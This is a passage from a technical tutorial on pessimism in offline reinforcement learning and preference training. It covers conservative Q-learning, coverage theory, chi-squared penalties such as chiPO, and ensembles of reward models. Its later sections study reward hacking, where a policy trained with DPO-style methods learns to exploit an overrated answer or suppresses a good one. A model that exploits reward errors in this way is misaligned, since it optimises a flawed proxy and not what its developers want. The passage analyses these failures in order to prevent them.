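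The error then moves backwards through the data, even if every recorded reward is accurate. Suppose $Q$ overrates an untried action by 10 in the last state of a recorded route, and that action looks best there. With γ = 0.9, the estimated value of the step before is too high by 9, the one before that by 8.1, and a step ten places back by 3.5.

Errors can also compound over repeated updates. Suppose a state always leads back to itself and every action earns 0, so its true value is 0. The data contain only one action, and the network always rates some untried action 20% higher than the recorded one. If the estimates start slightly above zero and the discount factor is 0.9, each update multiplies them by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 100 updates they are about 2,200 times as large.

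Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured far larger errors. A common defence against overestimation is to train several Q-networks and use the lowest estimate. On one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, this method overestimated the return by 26 trillion points with two networks and by 885,000 with twenty. They also report that untried actions could look better than recorded ones partway through training even with a million samples, so a large dataset does not prevent the problem by itself.

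### Constraining the policy or lowering the values

One remedy is to keep the policy close to the behaviour policy $\mu$, so that it rarely takes untried actions. In each state, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

A KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy $\mu$ has the same form as the RLHF penalty, with $\mu$ as the reference and a long-run value $Q(s,a)$ in place of the reward. The target distribution is proportional to $\mu(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, and a very large penalty weight $\beta$ turns the method into plain imitation. BRAC and BEAR, two algorithms from 2019, both constrain the policy to stay near the behaviour policy, though BEAR measures distance differently.

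Kumar and colleagues point out that most such methods need an estimate of the behaviour policy, which is hard to get when the data come from several people or programs. The constraint also does not correct errors in the value estimates. A network's estimates for different actions are linked, so an error on an untried action can affect the values of recorded ones. On one dataset, BEAR overestimated its policy's return by 1,399 points.

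Another problem is that the constraint doesn't fade as data accumulate. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, studied algorithms that learn a weight for each recorded state-action pair. A weight of 2 means the new policy should visit that pair twice as often as it appears in the data. They proved that, in some problems with more than one state, penalising departures from the behaviour policy makes the error shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of records. No coefficient avoids this, because a strong penalty biases the policy and a weak one allows weights that no real policy could produce. Their alternative penalises these impossible weights directly and achieves the $1/\sqrt N$ rate without penalising departures from the behaviour policy.

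The other main remedy is to leave the policy free and lower the values of poorly covered actions. (A third group of methods learns a model of the environment and makes the model itself pessimistic.)

### Deriving conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, is the best-known method that lowers values. Kumar and colleagues begin with the usual squared gap between $Q$ and its target, called the Bellman error, and add a charge for high values. Let $\nu(a|s)$ be a distribution over the actions whose values we want to lower. The loss is

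$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\nu}[Q(s,a)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

If $Q$ is a table with a separate entry for each action, we can minimise this one entry at a time. Within a state, action $a$ contributes $\lambda\,\nu(a)\,Q(a)+\frac12\mu(a)(Q(a)-y(a))^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(a)=y(a)-\lambda\,\frac{\nu(a)}{\mu(a)}.$$

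The deduction is large for actions that $\nu$ favours and the data rarely contain. But it also lowers the values of well-covered actions for no good reason. Kumar and colleagues therefore subtract the average value of the recorded actions from the penalty, which changes the result to

$$Q(a)=y(a)-\lambda\left(\frac{\nu(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right).$$

Actions that $\nu$ picks less often than the behaviour policy did now have their values raised.

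It remains to choose $\nu$. The dangerous actions are the ones with high estimates, so $\nu$ should favour those. Kumar and colleagues let it maximise the average value plus its own entropy. By the calculation that gave the target distribution for an entropy bonus, the best $\nu$ is proportional to $e^{Q}$, and

$$\max_\nu\big\{\mathbb{E}_\nu[Q(s,a)]+H(\nu)\big\}=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

This is where the log-sum-exp in CQL comes from. The full loss is

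$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The entropy term belongs to $\nu$, which exists only inside the penalty. It does not give the trained policy an entropy bonus.

We can solve this numerically for the four-answer example, taking the reference policy as the behaviour policy and λ = 1.

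| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| True reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CQL value | 1.18 | 0.84 | −0.28 | −1.27 |

The overrated answer D falls from first place to last. The choice of λ need not be precise, since even at λ = 0.1 D's value is about 0.33 and A's is 1.04.

However, D's low value depends on its share of the data, not on how many times it appears. If the dataset were 1,000 times larger with the same proportions, the CQL values would be identical, whereas a deduction based on counts would almost disappear. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller λ is enough with more data, but the user has to lower it.

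### What CQL guarantees

If λ is large enough, the first version of CQL's penalty, which has no data term, gives a lower bound on the true value of every action in the recorded states. This guarantee does not hold for every action once the second version adds the data term. In the table, for example, A's learned value is 1.18, which is above its true reward of 1.

Kumar and colleagues prove something weaker for the second version. When $\nu$ equals the policy, the policy's average value is a lower bound. The average deduction in a state is then

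$$\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right),$$

which is never negative and is zero only when the policy matches the behaviour policy. The sum is the χ² divergence between the two. They also prove that a policy which maximises its value under these estimates is maximising its return in the recorded data minus this divergence. So CQL does contain a constraint towards the behaviour policy, even though nobody has to estimate that policy separately.

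The guarantee for the log-sum-exp version holds only while the policy stays close to the one proportional to $e^{Q}$. In the example, that policy has an average CQL value of 0.79, below its true reward of 0.84, so the bound holds. A greedy policy that always answers A has a CQL value of 1.18, above its true reward of 1, so the bound fails. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the policy more slowly than the Q-network. Their proofs cover tabular and linear Q-functions and some kinds of neural network, but not deep networks in general.

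### What CQL's experiments reported

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For imitation, they used behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded actions without using the rewards.

| Task and data | Imitation | BEAR | BRAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert data | 109.0 | 110.3 | 3.7 | 109.9 |
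| Hopper, data from a mediocre policy | 29.0 | 47.6 | 32.3 | 58.0 |
| Walker, data from a mediocre policy | 6.6 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Hopper, random and expert data combined | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 26.5 | −2.5 | 39.2 |

CQL's largest gains came on datasets that combined good and bad behaviour. In the large maze, a policy had to join parts of several poor routes into a good one, which imitation can't do. With data from a single policy, CQL performed about as well as the best earlier method.

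"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" describes CQL as the only method to improve on imitation for the robotic hand, but in its own results for the pen task with cloned data, imitation scored 56.9 and the better CQL variant 40.3. All five comparison methods also have identical scores on two different walker datasets, probably because of a copying error, so at least one of those comparisons is unreliable.

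On Atari games, CQL's advantage was greatest when data were scarce. Given 1% of the experience of an ordinary game-playing agent, it scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two earlier methods. With 10% of the data, earlier methods did slightly better than CQL on two of the five games.

CQL also underestimated the actual return, as intended, on the three hopper datasets where Kumar and colleagues checked its estimates. The gap was 7 to 43 points, compared with 23 to 157 points for the version without the data term, so that term removed much of the unnecessary pessimism.

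### Why good data on one policy can be enough

CQL's deductions come from a penalty on the network, whereas theoretical work on pessimism usually analyses the count-based deduction described earlier, treating it as a margin of error. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) motivate this deduction in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* with a choice among several actions. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

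Suppose the data contain 480 trials of the best action and one trial of each of 20 others. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one of the 20 gave a reward of 1 on its only trial and so has the highest average reward. More data may not help, because a larger dataset can still include actions with only one trial.

The pessimistic rule picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound,

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\;\hat r(a)-b(a),\qquad b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2\,n(a)}},$$

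where $K$ is the number of actions, $n(a)$ is the number of trials of $a$, and δ is the acceptable chance that some estimate is off by more than its margin. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.42 for the best action and −0.83 for an action that paid 1 on its only trial.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose every estimate is within its margin. Then for any action $a$ that we might compare with the chosen one,

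$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a)-b(a)\;\ge\;r(a)-2b(a).$$

The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest bound. The chosen action is therefore worse than $a$ by at most $2b(a)$, which depends only on the data for $a$. For the rule that picks the action with the highest average, the same argument gives a loss of at most $b(a)+b(\hat a)$, where $\hat a$ is now the action that rule picks. To guarantee a small loss under that rule, we need good data on every action it could choose.

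This is the difference between single-policy and all-policy coverage. Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that in a game such as Go, where almost any position can be reached by some policy, the data needed for all-policy coverage grow with the number of positions.

Coverage is not enough when a function has to generalise across states. Che lists several combinations of assumptions under which some problems still need an impractical amount of data. In one, the function class can represent the value of every policy and the data cover every policy, but the data are recorded as separate steps instead of complete trajectories. Many positive results also require Bellman completeness, meaning that applying the Q-learning update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. A larger class can lack this property even when a smaller one has it, so making a network bigger does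 not always make the theory more applicable.

### From imitation to offline learning

Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a dataset by a single number, $C^*$, the coverage ratio for the optimal policy over states as well as actions. If $C^*=1$, the data come from an expert. Larger values mean the data contain more behaviour the expert would avoid.

When there is only one state, imitation can be better than pessimism. If the best action makes up more than half of the data, the chance that the most common action is not the best one falls exponentially with the number of records. If the best action makes up two thirds of the data, 100 records are enough to bring that chance below 0.3%. The error bound for the pessimistic rule shrinks only as $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, but it still holds when the best action makes up less than half of the data, where picking the most common action can fail completely.

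The pessimistic rule picks the action with the highest average when there is no margin, and the most common action when the margin is very large. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single margin size is optimal for both $C^*=1.5$ and $C^*=6$.

With $S\ge2$ states and one decision in each, pessimism does better. Its error, ignoring constants and logarithms, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}}+\frac{S}{N},$$

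and no method can improve on this in the worst case. The second term covers states where the best action never appears in the data. For expert data the first term is zero, so 100 times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 100, as in imitation learning. For $C^*=2$, the same increase reduces it by a factor of about 10. The rule achieves both rates without knowing $C^*$. For sequences of decisions, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved similar results at both ends of the range, up to factors that depend on how far ahead the policy must plan, and conjectured that they hold in between.

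This fits the hopper results, where behaviour cloning matched CQL on expert data but fell far behind on the combined data. Behaviour cloning is simpler, and may do just as well if a team knows that its data come from experts.

### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenged the idea that theory favours pessimism. They studied rules that pick the action with the highest

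$$\hat r(a)+\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(a)}}.$$

A negative $c$ is pessimistic, a positive $c$ is optimistic, and zero picks the highest average. They proved that all three are minimax optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, provided $c$ is not too large in either direction. This means no other rule has a substantially smaller worst-case loss. In the worst case, the action with the fewest trials has the best reward, and no rule can reliably find it.

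The rules behave very differently in particular cases. Suppose we have thousands of trials of five actions and one trial of each of five others. If the well-tested actions are good, the pessimistic rule picks one of them, while the optimistic rule is likely to pick a bad action that has barely been tested. If the well-tested actions are all bad, the pessimistic rule still picks one of them, while the optimistic rule correctly tries something else. Xiao and colleagues also proved that any rule that is optimal in one environment has an arbitrarily larger loss than the best strategy in some other environment.

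They do offer two arguments for pessimism. First, if a random five of ten actions with different average rewards are well tested, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism for at least 251 of the 252 possible sets of five. This compares guarantees, not actual losses, but in their simulations with 100 actions, each rule won in the kind of case where the theory favoured it. Second, pessimism is optimal if we judge a rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value from the data.

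If anything, the random-subset argument seems to overstate the case for optimism. People who collect data usually try to act well, so a dataset that contains every bad action and no good one should be rare.

Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, make a stronger case for pessimism. They accept that the minimax result leaves it with no special status, but point out that it gives guarantees against any policy the data cover, even when the data don't cover the best policy. They demonstrate this in a harder setting, where an adversary chooses the rewards in each round and the learner sees only the reward of an action chosen by the behaviour policy. A small pessimistic adjustment to the reward estimates limits the learner's total shortfall over $n$ rounds against a comparison policy $\pi$ to

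$$\sqrt{2\,n\log K\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}}.$$

Without the adjustment, the standard guarantee grows as $\sqrt{n/\min_a\mu(a)}$, so it depends on the rarest action even when the comparison policy never takes it. If the comparison action makes up half the data and the rarest action makes up one in 10,000 samples, the relevant ratio is 2 with the adjustment and 10,000 without it. The guarantee with the adjustment requires the learner to set its learning rate for the coverage in question. Gabbianelli and colleagues say that this does not settle the debate.

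The guarantee relative to covered policies is more relevant to preventing exploitation of errors. An optimistic rule can be minimax optimal and still select an action because almost nothing is known about it. That can be reasonable when a bad outcome would do little harm, but it would be hard to defend when choosing a medical treatment.

### When pessimism goes too far

Pessimism can also rule out good policies, because deductions accumulate over a sequence of decisions. When γ = 0.99, an average deduction of 0.1 per step lowers a long-run value by 10. The algorithm can then prefer a short route to a poor outcome over a long route to a good one.

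Deducting for uncertainty separately at every step often removes more in total than the uncertainty warrants. Suppose a route has 100 steps and each reward estimate has an independent error of about 0.1. The errors partly cancel, so the error in the total is about 1. Subtracting 0.1 at each step removes 10, as if every estimate were wrong in the same direction.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose being pessimistic only about a policy's total value from the starting state. For each candidate policy, their method considers every value function that approximately satisfies the Bellman equation on the data and takes the lowest value that any of them gives to the starting state. It then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. Because a single function has to fit all the data, the method cannot lower the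 estimate for one step independently of the others.

Under Bellman completeness, the method learns a policy at least roughly as good as any policy that the data cover. When rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features and there are few actions, it needs about $1/d$ as much data as an earlier method that subtracted a penalty at every step. Searching through all policies and value functions is impractical, so Xie and colleagues also give an efficient version, with somewhat weaker guarantees.

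### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline algorithms can learn good behaviour from completely wrong rewards. They replaced the rewards in the hopper datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The resulting policies often did much better than both the behaviour policy and imitation learning, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. The robot also went longer without falling, although none of the false rewards encouraged this. Li and colleagues saw similar effects with five algorithms, including CQL, on dozens of datasets.

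Their explanation has two parts. First, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm gives such low values to actions outside the data that the policy learns to stay within the data for as long as possible. They call this a survival instinct. Suppose every recorded reward is 0 and leaving the data has a value of −100. With γ = 0.99, a policy that leaves after 10 steps has a value of −90, one that leaves after 200 steps has −13, and one that never leaves has 0. The policy that stays longest has the highest value, even though the rewards contain no information.

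Second, staying within the data must lead to good behaviour. Recordings of the hopper end when it falls, so the agent stays within the data by remaining upright. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias. They illustrate it on a grid where the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. The recordings stop early if the agent touches lava but continue indefinitely once it reaches the key. A pessimistic algorithm found the key with all three kinds of false reward. Imitation failed because a sequence of copied actions could lead the agent outside the data, even though each action was in the data.

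Negated rewards require stronger pessimism. If the true reward is up to 1 per step, staying in the data forever could have a value as low as −100 under the negated reward, so the algorithm must value leaving the data below that. Li and colleagues proved the effect for a range of pessimistic algorithms, but they do not list CQL, so the evidence for CQL is experimental.

These results suggest that conservative methods can limit how far a policy exploits a wrong reward, as well as wrong value estimates. But the protection comes from the data, so if the hopper's recordings had continued after each fall, the policy could also have stayed within them by lying on the ground. Li and colleagues note that broader data can therefore make a policy more sensitive to reward errors, even though such data improve the best policy an agent could learn from a correct reward. They also warn that a dataset with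 the opposite bias could prevent good behaviour even with the right reward.

The finding also means that a high benchmark score on the hopper may partly reflect when the recordings stopped, so it isn't clear how much of the score comes from an algorithm's ability to use rewards. Li and colleagues recommend also training every algorithm on wrong rewards and comparing the results, a control that the 2020 comparison between CQL and its rivals did not include.

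### Pessimism need not keep a policy diverse

Pessimism does not in itself preserve diversity. The lower-confidence-bound rule selects one action per state, which is why the pessimistic policy dropped B in the earlier example.

CQL can do the same. A greedy policy would always answer A, whose CQL value is higher than B's only because A is more common in the data.

Whether CQL preserves diversity in practice depends on how developers turn its values into a policy. The Atari version uses Q-learning and takes the highest-valued action. The robot version is built on soft actor-critic, whose entropy bonus makes the policy proportional to $e^{Q}$ when its temperature is 1. In the example, that policy gives A 49% and B 35%, but also gives the two wrong answers a combined 16%. A policy that exactly maximised the proxy reward minus the χ² penalty at λ = 1 would keep A and B in their original proportions,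 giving A 62%, B 31%, C 5% and D 1.5%.

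## Pessimism in preference training and penalties stronger than KL

A fixed set of human preferences covers a limited number of answers, usually ones generated by the reference policy. Training a language model on these preferences moves the policy towards other answers, which nobody has labelled. Engineers who train a robot from old recordings have the same problem. DPO has this problem because it never samples from the policy. Reinforcement learning against a reward model does sample new answers, but these don't improve the reward model unless people label them.

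Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether overoptimisation in preference training is unavoidable because the data contain too little information, or whether the usual algorithms use the data poorly. Offline theory suggests that the algorithms are the problem, since a pessimistic rule needs good data on only one good policy. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to supply this pessimism.

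### A KL penalty with too little data

Their example has four possible answers. With 1,000 labelled pairs, the reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers 0.05% of the time, and one of these is worth 1 and the other 0. The rest of the time it gives a common bad answer, worth 0. The developers know all this except which rare answer is worth 1.

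About 14% of such datasets contain neither rare answer. The two possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. With β = 0.05, the KL target for the wrong reward function puts 96% probability on the worthless rare answer, and its average true reward is 0.02. The safe answer's probability falls from 50% to 4%, even though people preferred it whenever they compared it with the bad one. Other researchers have seen DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected answers in real training runs.

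A stronger penalty helps a lot in this example. At β = 0.15 the true reward is 0.47, close to the safe answer's 0.50. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which a strong penalty loses too much reward. They prove that no β then works well for DPO. With constant probability, its loss is at least proportional to $1/\log n$ for $n$ labelled pairs, while their own method achieves $1/\sqrt n$. Going from a thousand pairs to a million halves $1/\log n$ and divides $1/\sqrt n$ by about 32.

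### What a χ² penalty controls

A reward model learns from the reference policy's answers, so its errors are small on average over those answers. We need to know how large they can be on average over the trained policy's answers. Write $\Delta(a)$ for the estimated reward minus the true reward. Reweighting the average and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]\big|=\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\Delta\right]\right|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]}.$$

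The first factor is the mean squared error under the reference policy, which reward-model training reduces. The second is the average coverage ratio, written $C_\pi$ here, and it equals 1 plus the χ² divergence of the policy from the reference. (Preference data determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so the full proof works with differences between pairs of answers.)

In the example with answers A to D, the only error is 2 points on D, which has a reference probability of 1%, so the mean squared error is 0.04. A policy that always answers D has $C_\pi=100$, so the inequality bounds its error at $\sqrt{0.04\times100}=2$, which equals the actual error.

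The inequality leads directly to a guarantee. Let $e$ be the square root of the mean squared error. For any positive β, $e\sqrt{C_\pi}$ is at most $\frac{\beta}{2}C_\pi+\frac{e^2}{2\beta}$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{true}}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\frac{\beta}{2}C_\pi-\frac{e^2}{2\beta}.$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so training with a χ² penalty raises a lower bound on the true reward. For any policy $\pi^\star$, if we set $\beta=e/\sqrt{C_{\pi^\star}}$, the trained policy is worse than $\pi^\star$ by at most $2e\sqrt{C_{\pi^\star}}$. This bound depends on the coverage of $\pi^\star$ but not of other policies, as with the lower-confidence-bound rule in offline reinforcement learning.

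The KL penalty has a similar guarantee, but the deduction depends on the average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ under the reference policy, which can be large even when the mean squared error is small. At β = 0.1, D alone contributes about 4.9 million to that average.

### From DPO to χPO

Huang and colleagues turn this idea into a method called χPO by changing one function in DPO's loss. Write $z=\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$. For a penalty of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(z)]$, the reward and the optimal policy are usually related by

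$$r(a)=\beta f'(z)+\text{constant}.$$

For KL, $f(z)=z\log z$, which gives the $\log z$ in DPO. For half the χ² divergence, $f(z)=\frac12(z-1)^2$, which gives $z$. But a χ² penalty alone can make the optimal probability of an answer exactly zero, and the formula then fails for that answer. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty as well, because it prevents zero probabilities. The sum of the two penalties gives

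$$\phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

χPO replaces $\log z$ with $\phi(z)$ for both answers in each pair and limits the difference between the two scores to a fixed range.

When $z$ is large, $\phi(z)$ grows almost in proportion to $z$, so the same increase in probability requires a far larger reward gap than under KL. If rewards span a range of $R$, the optimal policy can make an answer at most $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as the reference does. Under KL, the factor can approach $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are 21 and 485 million.

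For answers A to D, the two targets compare as follows.

| β | D under KL | D under χPO | True reward, KL | True reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 37.7% | 3.8% | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 8.8% | 0.004 | 0.91 |

The stronger penalty does slightly worse at β = 1 because it also slows the removal of C. It only delays exploitation, since D still reaches 93% at β = 0.01. In the example with two rare answers, χPO's target at β = 0.05 gives the worthless answer a probability of only 0.5% and has a true reward of 0.497.

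The formal guarantee is that χPO's loss relative to any policy $\pi^\star$ is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^\star}\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. For DPO, the corresponding result needs good coverage of every candidate.

The bound includes a multiplier of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for $R=5$. The multiplier is this large because people almost always choose an answer that is far better than the alternative, so it is hard to tell from their choices how much better it is. The best β also depends on $C_{\pi^\star}$, which developers don't know. Setting β proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ avoids the need to know it, but the loss then grows with $C_{\pi^\star}$ instead of its square root. The result also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and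 C to A, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on single-policy coverage.

### The experiments and a failed reproduction

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a standard dataset for training models to summarise online posts. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
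| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO and the best setting for both methods, and the difference between them there is smaller than the standard errors. So the experiment gives good evidence that χPO tolerates weak penalties and long training, but almost none that it beats a well-tuned DPO. Part of the difference at β = 0.005 is expected, because χPO adds a second penalty at the same β and so regularises more.

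Even this result is uncertain. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, a study mainly of entropy bonuses, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) report that they could not reproduce the χ² results. They give no set-up or figures, so it is unclear whether χPO itself failed or some detail of the implementation differed. They also could not reproduce DPO's published performance on another dataset using its official code, which suggests that results in this area are sensitive to such details. Huang and colleagues call their own evaluation preliminary, and the mathematical case for χPO is considerably stronger than the experimental one.

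### Pessimism combined with a KL penalty

One result seems at first to favour KL. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove that pessimism combined with a KL penalty can reach an error of ε with about $1/\varepsilon$ samples, while χPO's guarantee needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 samples compared with 10,000.

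Their algorithm estimates the reward of each answer, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and puts the lowered estimate $\hat r$ into the usual formula for the KL target. This is the combination that gave a true reward of 0.996 in the four-answer example. The fast rate comes from the curvature of the KL-regularised objective. Near the top of a curved hill, a small step sideways loses very little height, so a small error in the reward causes a much smaller loss:

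$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big].$$

At β = 1, a typical reward error of 0.1 causes a loss of at most 0.01, and an error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.0001. The mean squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so the loss does too.

Pessimism allows the average on the right to be taken under the optimal policy $\pi^*$ alone. Without it, the average has to be taken under a policy between $\pi^*$ and the learned one, which may favour overrated answers with little data. If the estimates never exceed the true rewards, moving from $\pi^*$ towards the learned policy shifts probability away from the answers with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest under $\pi^*$, and single-policy coverage is enough. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion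 to the coverage ratio of $\pi^*$.

None of this contradicts Huang and colleagues, whose guarantee for χPO concerns true reward with no penalty, because Zhao and colleagues measure the shortfall on the regularised objective. To get a true reward within about $\varepsilon$ of that of some policy whose KL from the reference is $K$, β can be at most about $\varepsilon/K$, since the penalty takes $\beta K$ off that policy's score. The required number of samples, which is proportional to $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, then becomes $K/\varepsilon^2$, so the advantage of scaling with $1/\varepsilon$ is lost. The coverage ratio of the KL target can also grow exponentially as β falls.

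Zhao and colleagues find that, with a χ² penalty, only about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples are enough, without pessimistic estimates or a coverage condition. In their simulations, poor coverage increased the error under KL but made little difference under χ² once there were enough samples. Poor data still do harm. A χ² penalty keeps the best policy for the penalised objective close to the reference, which makes that policy easy to find but may also limit its reward.

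### When a single label misleads

These guarantees for χPO and for KL with pessimism assume that the reference policy produced the labelled answers. Developers often use an existing dataset of other models' answers instead. The inequality above then doesn't apply, because the reward model's errors are small under the policy that produced the dataset, while the penalty measures distance from the reference policy.

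*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies this case and distinguishes two failures, both due to chance. In Type I reward hacking, a bad answer with few labels looks good, and the model learns to give it often. In Type II, a good answer with few labels looks bad, and training suppresses it, leaving the model worse than before training. Both happen easily, because 27% of the time people prefer an answer that is one point worse.

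They construct cases with three answers and rewards between 0 and 1 in which DPO, χPO and two other variants of DPO suffer from Type I hacking. The loss exceeds 0.15 with a probability of at least 10%, even though the best answer makes up more than half of the data. In a similar case for Type II, the initial model is already the best available policy, and training lowers its reward by more than 0.1 with the same probability. A small divergence from the initial model doesn't rule out either failure. For χPO, these proofs cover only some values of β.

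Ordinary pessimism helps with Type I but not with Type II, because it only guarantees a policy about as good as the best one that the data cover, and the initial model may have been better than that. Rashidinejad and Tian address Type I by maximising reward under pessimistic assumptions with a weighted form of entropy. They address Type II by gradually changing the preference labels during training so that untrustworthy comparisons stop affecting the model. The combined method, POWER-DL, scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 higher on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality. It also maintained or improved performance on school mathematics problems, whereas DPO sometimes reduced it sharply. These scores show that the method works well overall, but not how much of the gain came from preventing either kind of hacking.

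### Adding an imitation loss

Three groups proposed a simpler remedy in 2024, which is to add an imitation term to DPO's loss. In one version, the term raises the log-probability of the reference policy's answers, and in another, of the answers people preferred.

The justification starts from a pessimistic objective, which scores each policy under the reward function that is worst for it, among those that fit the preferences well, and selects the policy with the highest score. This is hard to compute for a language model. If we can swap the order and choose the reward function before the policy, the problem reduces to DPO with an imitation term. The swap is valid when the class of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. The class of functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent is generally not convex.

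Huang and colleagues show that training can still pick the wrong reward function in the case of the two rare answers. The two reward functions fit the data equally well and their policies have the same imitation loss, so the combined loss can't separate them. If the class of reward functions were convex, it would include their average, which values both rare answers at 0.5. The method would choose that average, and the resulting policy would almost always give the safe answer.

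Rashidinejad and Tian object that this kind of proof requires training to change the model's predictions about answers that never appear in the data, which they say gradient-based training would not do. The objection is right for a model with a separate parameter for each answer. But a neural network shares its parameters across answers, so training on some does change its predictions about others, and the failure remains possible. A four-answer example can't show how often it happens in practice. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO with an imitation term suffers from Type II hacking, but they don't list it among the methods they prove suffer from Type I. The imitation term therefore seems a reasonable precaution against overrated rare answers, though it has no general guarantee for neural networks.

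### Ensembles of reward models

A more direct form of pessimism lowers the reward where the reward model is unsure. Developers can train several reward models with different random seeds or data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The policy's reward is then the lowest of the scores, or their average minus a multiple of their spread. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles help reduce overoptimisation.

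An ensemble detects only errors on which its members differ. Suppose five models score an answer, each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score averages 1.16 below the true value. If all five also share a bias of 2 points because labellers like confident prose, the lowest score averages 0.84 above the true value. Models with the same architecture, trained on the same preferences, probably share many biases. Taking the lowest of several estimates failed badly for Q-learning on the hopper data, but a reward model for single answers doesn't use bootstrapping, so ensembles should work better for reward models.

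### Penalising the states a policy reaches

So far, each prompt has led to a single answer. When a policy makes many decisions in a row, small changes in its actions can lead it to very different situations. Suppose that on the first of 100 steps, the reference policy has a 1% chance of entering a room it can never leave, while the trained policy has a 50% chance and otherwise acts exactly like the reference. The KL between their actions is 1.6 nats in total, or 0.016 per step, but the trained policy spends half of its time in a room where the reference spends 1%.

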